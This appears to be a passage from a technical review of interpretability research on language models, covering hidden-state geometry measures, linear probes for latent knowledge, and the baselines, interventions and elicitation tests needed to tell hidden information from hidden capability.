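Li, Li and colleagues' last experiment is stronger because it changes the geometry directly. They trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text with an extra term in the loss that rewards spreading hidden states apart. At the learning rate that worked best, the term lowered perplexity from 83.0 to 82.0 after 1,000 steps, a drop in cross-entropy of about 0.01 nats. When they penalised spread instead, perplexity rose to 101.7, an increase of about 0.20 nats.

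The effect was larger when they trained on both Wikipedia and Python code and pushed the two kinds of text apart. Perplexity fell from 166.9 to 155.2 on Wikipedia and from 22.1 to 20.5 on code.

This is good evidence that spread can affect how quickly a model learns, at least early in training. The comparison exaggerates the difference between the two interventions, because the researchers tuned the strength of the reward but report only one strength for the penalty. Only longer runs would show whether the benefit lasts. The experiment doesn't show that spread contains information beyond loss, since the improvement was in loss.

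### Measuring texts through a model

Researchers also use geometric measures to test text quality, by having one model process text that another has written. Yusupov and colleagues used six models to process film reviews and scientific abstracts written by people or by eight other models. For each text, they treated the hidden states of its tokens as a cloud of points, calculated eight geometric measures at every layer and averaged the results.

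Text length was a serious confound. The average human text had 135 tokens, while some models wrote up to 250. A shorter text provides fewer points, which limits measures such as effective rank and affects others too. The total size of the hidden states and one estimate of intrinsic dimension both had correlations above 0.7 with length. When the researchers removed the part of each measure that length could predict, these two lost most of their ability to distinguish the writers. Effective rank was much less affected, with the writer's identity accounting for 18% of its variation before the correction and 16% after.

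The study then used a version of the added-prediction test to identify which of six models had written a text. A baseline using ordinary text statistics, such as word count, perplexity, readability and variety of vocabulary, was right 69% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Adding all eight geometric measures raised this to 78%. On simplified abstracts, accuracy rose from 63% to 70%.

This improves on a sensible baseline, but recognising a writer's style is different from judging quality. After the correction for length, most correlations between the geometric measures and standard measures of text quality were below 0.3. The clearest correlation was with variety of vocabulary, at about 0.54 for two estimates of intrinsic dimension, and it was weaker on other tasks.

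The results also depended heavily on which model read the text. For human-written texts, the choice of model accounted for 88% to 97% of the variation in the measures. The geometric measures distinguished human from generated text better than text statistics did with two of the six models, and worse with the other four.

Yusupov and colleagues studied differences between texts, so their results can't show whether a model's geometry predicts that model's abilities. But their lesson about length also applies to comparisons between models, because researchers who compare the geometry of two models' answers could mistake a difference in length for a difference in ability. Giving both models the same texts helps, although models that divide text into tokens differently will still produce different numbers of points. The 9-point gain shows that geometry can pass a test of this kind when it is used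 to predict something specific.

### A difference that both loss and spectra missed?

In *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*, Xu (2026) claimed that neither loss curves nor measures of the spectrum detect an important difference between small and large models. The claim is based on a measure called Subspace PGA, which compares two sets of distances between the hidden states of 1,000 texts. One set uses all directions except a dominant one that Xu removes first. The other uses only the 100 directions that the unembedding amplifies most.

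If the two sets rank pairs of texts similarly, the 100 directions preserve the layer's geometry. Xu repeated the comparison with 100 random sets of directions and calculated

z = (correlation for the amplified directions − average for random directions) ÷ standard deviation for random directions

A moderate difference in correlation can produce a large negative z-score when the correlations for random directions vary little. For example, if the amplified directions give a correlation of 0.60 and the random ones average 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.01, z is −25.

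In Pythia models with at least 2,048 dimensions, z stayed positive through the intermediate layers. In smaller models, it fell below zero in some late layers during training, reaching −32 in Pythia-410M, but recovered at the final layer. Loss kept improving throughout training. Xu concluded that the small models' geometry was no longer organised for prediction in those late layers.

Some of the evidence supports a weaker conclusion. In Pythia-410M, z became negative in layers where the effective rank had fallen below 100, so at least one measure of the spectrum changed. The difference also tracks the models' width, which anyone comparing them would already know, and Xu did not test whether the difference affects any ability. Removing the five or ten directions with the most variance made z positive again in all but the narrowest model, so the result depends heavily on a few dominant directions.

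In November 2026, Xu replaced this preprint with the paper on the smallest singular directions of the unembedding. The new paper undermines a key assumption of the preprint, that directions outside the top 100 are irrelevant to prediction. Its experiments divide all the directions into 20 equal bands, from most to least amplified. For each text, they replace the part of the final hidden state that lies in one band with its average over other texts. Replacing the part in the least amplified band produced the disproportionate effect on predictions described earlier.

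For example, suppose "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of almost 0.5. Raising one logit by 1 and lowering the other by 1 changes the probabilities to about 0.88 and 0.12. The squared logit distance is only 2, but the KL divergence is 0.43 nats. Now suppose the change instead affects 1,000 other tokens, each with a probability of one in a million, raising half of their logits by 1 and lowering the other half by 1. The squared logit distance is 1,000, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0005 nats.

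The two most likely tokens were involved in 85% to 99% of the change in predictions beyond what random changes caused. The effect on loss was large on average but small for the typical text, because it was concentrated where those tokens differed most along that band.

Xu also deleted the least amplified 5%, 10% or 20% of directions from the unembedding. In every model, this raised the loss more than deleting the same number of random directions, although it moved the logits less in nearly all of them. When Xu instead chose directions by their estimated effect on predictions, deleting 10% or 20% did less harm than random deletion in all ten models. In this test, loss revealed damage that a measure of distance would understate, which is the reverse of the claim that geometry reveals what loss misses.

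The earlier claim therefore holds only in a narrower form. A negative z shows that distances between hidden states depend mainly on directions outside the 100 most amplified, but it doesn't show that those distances have stopped being useful for prediction. Pythia-410M's hidden states have 1,024 dimensions, so the top 100 directions leave out more than 900, including the band that matters most for its size. Small models may still differ from large ones in their late layers, but the new experiments changed only the final hidden state, so they don't show what the weakly amplified directions do earlier in the model.

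## Telling hidden information from hidden capability

A probe can sometimes read the right answer from a model's hidden states when the model itself answers wrongly. Before calling this a hidden ability, a researcher needs four pieces of evidence, each of which rules out a different mistake:

1. **The probe beats its control task.** If it doesn't, the probe may have learned the task from its own training labels.
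2. **The probe beats the best reading of the outputs.** If it doesn't, the information isn't hidden, and someone without access to the hidden states could find it.
3. **Changing the structure changes the model's behaviour.** If it doesn't, the model may carry the information without using it.
4. **Prompting, sampling or light fine-tuning brings the ability out.** If nothing does, there is evidence of information but not of a capability.

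Eliciting a capability from a model is enough to show that the model has it, by definition. The other tests show whether the structure in the hidden states is related to that capability.

### When the probe learns the task itself

A control task with random labels detects a probe that memorises, but it can miss one that learns a rule. Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, each 1 or −1, and the correct label is "yes" when they match. A linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right. A larger probe can get all four by learning to compare the numbers, even if the model never compares them. Random labels follow no rule, so the larger probe might do badly on them and appear trustworthy.

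This is why most studies use linear probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives the same reason, and scores each probe only on questions the probe was not trained on. A linear probe can still learn from the wording of a text if the hidden states preserve it. Training a classifier on the text alone, with the same labels, shows how much of the probe's score can be reached without the model.

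Another control replaces the model's hidden states with those of a different model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Probes on another model's hidden states mostly did as well as probes on the model's own. Both probes may simply detect hard questions, since the models were both right or both wrong on about 75% to 80% of questions. On questions that only one model got right, probes on the model's own hidden states did about 5% better for factual questions and no better for mathematics.

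A probe for correctness may also be detecting something related to correctness. According to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling an association, and a model can recall a false association through nearly the same internal process as a true one.

### Answers that a model recognises but never gives

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues define a model's knowledge of a question as K, the share of all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer in which the correct answer scores higher. They say a model has hidden knowledge if some score based on its hidden states gives a clearly higher average K than every score based on its output probabilities.

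They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For the hidden states, they trained a linear probe on about 2,000 other questions. They compared it with three output scores:

- the probability of generating the answer
- the same probability adjusted for the answer's length
- the probability of "True" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct

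One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Gemma's probability of generating each answer ranked the correct one higher in three pairs, its probability of "True" did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

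The probe had a higher K than any output score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The gap averaged 40% in relative terms, so a rise in K from 0.5 to 0.7 would count as 40%. The probability of "True" was always the best of the three output scores. Llama's gap was only 14%, but it would have been larger without this score, because the other two did considerably worse.

K compares answers to the same question, so a probe can't gain an advantage just by detecting which questions are hard. But the probe learned from labelled answers, unlike the output scores. The definition also covers every possible output score, while the experiment tested only three. A fairer comparison would train a classifier on those three scores with the same labels.

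For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, so the researchers added the correct answer to the set of candidates. For 7.2% of all questions, the model never gave a correct answer and had less than a 1% chance of generating the added one, yet the probe ranked every correct answer above every wrong one. The 9% figure mentioned earlier is based on a less strict criterion.

Some of these cases could be luck. The 7.2% is about one in eight of the questions with no correct sample. Random scores would also rank the correct answer first about one time in eight if there were seven wrong answers, but only about 1% of the time if there were 100. Sampling 1,000 answers probably produces many more than seven distinct wrong answers for most questions about authors or spouses, but the Volvo question had only four.

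The result also concerns recognising an answer, which is easier than producing it. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, while choosing the most probable answer raised it to 22.3%. The probe would have reached 32.0% only if someone had added the correct answers to the samples.

### Restricting the answer to yes or no

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* describes a test in which the model judges a conclusion that the researchers supply and answers only "yes" or "no". The length and style of the answer therefore can't reveal whether it is right.

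In the first task, the language model Qwen3-0.6B had to decide whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Half the conclusions were valid, and the others differed from a valid one by a single change. The model answered yes all 1,200 times. A linear probe, tested on forms of argument that weren't in its training data, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen valid conclusion higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

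Most of this seemingly large hidden ability was visible in the logits. The logit of "yes" was always higher than that of "no", so the model always answered yes. But the difference was usually larger for valid conclusions, and it separated them from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887. Counting an answer as yes only when the difference was at least about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

| Task | Model | Yes–no logit difference (AUC) | Probe (AUC) |
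|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Logic | Qwen3-4B | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Logic | Qwen3-8B | 0.980 | 0.989 |
| Short paths | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| Long paths | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.538 | 0.581 |

The gap almost disappeared in the larger models. The probe also succeeded partly because some invalid conclusions sounded implausible. Without the premises, a probe still reached 0.817.

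The path task avoids this problem. An ant makes a series of moves on a grid, and the model judges whether a statement about the ant's final position is true. Every false position is the true end of another path, so nobody can tell from the position alone whether it is right. A probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500.

With two or three moves, the probe did clearly better than the logit difference. Changing the threshold can't close this gap, because AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. This is the study's best evidence that the model contains information missing from its outputs, although it comes from one small model and the probe misordered about three in ten pairs. With four to six moves, neither method detected much information, probably because the model had not computed the position.

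The researchers also let models write their own conclusions, as in most earlier studies. When answers were labeled by keywords, ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and format, predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.870, and the probe with 0.856. With more careful labels from two strong language models, the features reached 0.947 for Qwen3-4B and the probe reached 0.818. The models often failed by writing fragments, so their mistakes were easy to see. Under these conditions, a high probe score can't establish that anything is hidden.

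### Scoring multiple-choice answers

The size of a gap also depends on the choice of output score. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, argue that a model's hidden states contain more information about correct answers than its outputs show. Using 50 multiple-choice questions, they calculated the average difference between a model's hidden states for correct and incorrect answers. They then scored each answer to a new question by how far its hidden state pointed in the direction of that difference.

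On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this method chose the right answer 80% of the time for Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with 48% for the output score. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 29% to 80%.

The output score was the probability of each answer's text, averaged over its tokens. This is called cloze scoring. Its serious weakness is that the model gets one answer at a time, so it can't compare the options, and a correct answer can score badly because its wording is unusual. The usual alternative gives the model all the options, labeled with letters, and compares the probabilities of the letters.

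Armstrong and colleagues used cloze scoring as their baseline, so some of the advantage may come from a weak way of reading the outputs.

The gains were largest on TruthfulQA, at 38 to 52 points, but they required 50 labelled examples from TruthfulQA itself. A direction learned from ARC-Challenge improved accuracy by only 5 to 13 points in the three smaller models. Many correct TruthfulQA answers deny a popular belief, so the method may have learned to recognise a style of answer from the examples. A classifier trained on the answers' text would help settle this.

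Armstrong and colleagues also used the method to choose among five model-generated answers to each TriviaQA question. Accuracy fell from 36.0% to 35.3%, although a perfect choice would have raised it to 46.7%. They think the method failed because these answers were formatted differently from the short ones used to find the direction.

### A large gap with unequal training

*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) emphasises how much models fail to express. The researchers tested whether hidden states show if a user's request requires an AI system to look up outside information, process it or change something in the world. Each of these three properties is either present or absent, which gives eight types of request. For example, a request for an athlete's current club needs outside information, while a request to set an alarm requires changing something.

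They trained linear probes on 1,600 labelled requests and tested them on 920 others. For comparison, they explained the categories to each model, gave it four examples and asked it to classify the same requests in words. They also trained three classifiers on the text of the requests without using the language models' hidden states. The table shows how often each method got all three properties right:

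| Model | Model's own answer | Best text-only classifier | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.0% | 86.0% | 94.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 59.7% | 86.0% | 92.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.5% | 86.0% | 94.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.4% | 86.0% | 92.5% |

The probes beat the models' answers by 25 to 38 points. But a classifier trained on only the text and labels closes about 65% to 83% of each gap, so much of the probes' advantage comes from learning the researchers' categories. These can be subtle. For instance, a request to find a hotel doesn't count as changing anything, even if the user plans to book a room. The models received a description of this rule, but their four examples were too few to include one of each type.

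The remaining 7 to 9 points suggest that some information is easier to extract from hidden states than from the text. The probes' advantage over the text-only classifiers was larger on requests with misleading wording, where the probes scored 58% to 62% and the best text-only classifier scored 39%. Choo and colleagues don't report the models' own answers on this set, so the result can't show that the outputs miss the extra information. They also acknowledge that the models might output the same labels if prompted or trained differently.

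### Why the studies reach different conclusions

The probes are similar in all these studies, but the comparisons are not:

| Study | What the probe or direction competes with | Its advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues | Best of three untrained output scores | 40% in K |
| *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* | Yes–no logit difference | 0.01 to 0.12 in AUC |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Probability of each answer's text | Up to 52 points |
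| Choo and colleagues | Written answers after four examples | 25 to 38 points |

The first difference is how much of the output the researchers use. A model calculates its logits from the final hidden state and chooses its answer from the logits. Each step can lose information but can't add any. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* expresses the information missing from the logits as

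missing information = H(correct answer | logits) − H(correct answer | hidden state)

H is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal reader. If the logits leave 0.5 nats of uncertainty and the hidden state leaves 0.3, the logits are missing 0.2 nats of information that the hidden state contains. Comparing a probe with the model's chosen answer doesn't measure this gap, because it also counts any information lost when the model turned its logits into an answer.

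The second difference is that the probe is trained on 1,600 labels and the output score uses none. The labels let the probe learn the researchers' categories and correct a bad threshold. The comparison isolates the value of hidden states only if the output score can use the same labelled examples.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* comes closest to this design. The researchers trained a baseline error predictor on the prompt, the answer, token probabilities and the consistency of repeated answers, then measured the improvement from adding hidden states. When the models named entries in cybersecurity catalogues, AUC rose by 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama. On multiple-choice questions, it rose by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama, and Llama's gain was still 0.039 when the baseline included the full text of the response. The catalogue task left little room for improvement,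 because the entry Qwen named was enough to predict errors with an AUC of 0.98.

Other studies also find that better baselines shrink the gap without always removing it. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, reports that controlling for output confidence removed 60% of the probe signal on average across 14 models. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that reuse the same layers. There, hidden states added 0.153 to the AUC of token probabilities, but the gain fell to about 0.05 once the baseline included facts about each question, such as prompt length. Yet when a question had produced one right and one wrong response, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline. This comparison controls for question difficulty, but the sample is small.

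There is also evidence of a more substantial gap. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model trained on hidden states with a few dozen labels often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's written answers did. The labels give the linear model an advantage, but the researchers also beat the written answers without any labels for the statistic being predicted. This held for models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap could still reflect related information, such as a region's general wealth, rather than a stored figure that the model does not output.

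Together, the results suggest a modest gap on some tasks. The largest gaps come from comparing a trained probe with a single written answer or an untrained output score.

### Changing the structure

A model may contain information that has no effect on its behaviour. The distilled bird classifiers described earlier recognised species well whether or not the birds' attributes were easy to read from the final layer. To test whether a model uses a structure, researchers have to change that structure and see how the model's behaviour responds. A common method is patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another run.

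*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) applies patching to image models that count objects. Probes could decode the count from certain final-layer states, but patching those states didn't change the model's answer. Patching middle-layer states did change the answer, even though probes could decode little about the count from them. Probe accuracy therefore doesn't reliably indicate which information a model uses.

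A probe may also detect what the model is about to write instead of what it has decided. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tested this in models that reason in writing before they answer. One intervention often changed which candidate answer the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the intervention. This test was exploratory. The researchers drew no causal conclusion from the main experiment because it failed a check they had set in advance.

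Interventions need their own controls, because a large enough change will disrupt almost any behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) interpreted an intervention's effect only if the model still gave a valid true-or-false answer. It also compared its interventions with changes to random features, and measured how far each shifted the output probabilities from the original predictions. The most effective intervention shifted them by a KL divergence of 0.11 nats, while the random changes barely shifted them.

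These checks don't rule out an intervention that supplies the answer. Adding a large enough multiple of the unembedding row for "Paris" to a final hidden state could make a model answer "Paris" to any question, even if it knew nothing about France. An intervention is better evidence if it uses the model's own state from the same question and works on questions that weren't used to design it.

Even then, it matters where the state came from. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* took hidden states from runs where a model reasoned in writing and patched them into runs where it answered immediately. On average, 17% of these states recovered the answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% did in Qwen 2.5 7B. Some of the states therefore contained information the model could use, but the model had produced them while working through the problem, so the experiment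 doesn't show that the answer was already hidden in the immediate run.

*Inside-Out*, *Structured but Silent* and the study of yes-or-no answers include no such interventions. Calculating Concept Energy involves no intervention either.

### Bringing the ability out

The last step is to test whether the model can perform the task without a probe. Qwen3-0.6B easily passes this test on the logic task. Four worked examples raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%, almost exactly as much as changing the threshold did, and had much the same effect on the logits. Letting the model reason at length raised its accuracy to 90%, about the same as the probe's. The model had an ability that its always-yes answers didn't show, but ordinary prompting was enough to reveal it.

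Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that letting models reason first also brought out correct answers that they otherwise practically never gave, even to simple factual questions. If a fact is missing from 1,000 immediate answers, the number sampled in *Inside-Out*, the model may therefore still be able to produce it. However, invented facts in the reasoning made a wrong final answer more likely.

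*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports a similar result for 13 models. The researchers used the models' behaviour, without probes, to separate facts a model had stored from facts it could recall directly. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, and far fewer of those that weren't stored. Researchers can find this kind of hidden knowledge from outputs if they ask in more than one way.

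Fine-tuning is harder to interpret because it can teach a new ability as well as bring out an old one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that accuracy can rise with more data in either case, and proposes measuring how much information about the task training adds to the model's weights. If the model already has the ability, a small amount of data may be enough to bring it out.

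Factual questions allow a simpler test. Researchers could fine-tune a model on questions about 100 books and then ask it who wrote 100 others. The training examples can teach the model how to answer, but they don't show who wrote the other books. If the model's accuracy on those books rises well above what it could get by guessing common authors, it must already have had the information.

The same test doesn't work for a skill such as addition, because a few thousand sums can teach a model the rule. One option is to give the same training to an earlier checkpoint that lacks the structure. If the later checkpoint learns much faster, the structure may be helping, although the later checkpoint has usually improved in many other ways.

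Failure to elicit an ability is also inconclusive, since a better prompt might succeed. For the short paths, the probe detected information that the logit difference did not, but the researchers don't report whether longer reasoning let the model use it. That case is still a good candidate for a hidden ability, so elicitation is worth trying there.

### Labelled probes and unlabelled measures

All these probing studies use correct labels to search for a particular property. Effective rank, intrinsic dimension and barcodes use no labels and describe the whole set of hidden states. Shuffling the labels would reduce a probe trained on them to chance accuracy but leave the unlabelled measures unchanged.

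*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trains a linear probe on hidden states for TruthfulQA answers, labeled as correct or incorrect, and separately estimates the intrinsic dimension of those states. The probe's weights give a direction associated with correctness, but the dimension estimate contains no information about which answers are correct.

A successful probe therefore isn't evidence that effective rank or a barcode reveals the same ability. Suppose 100 directions have equal variance, and one of them separates correct answers from wrong ones. A linear probe could find that direction, but the effective rank would be 100 even if the direction carried only noise. To connect a measure computed without labels to an ability, researchers would have to compare models that are otherwise alike and show that the measure changes when the ability does.
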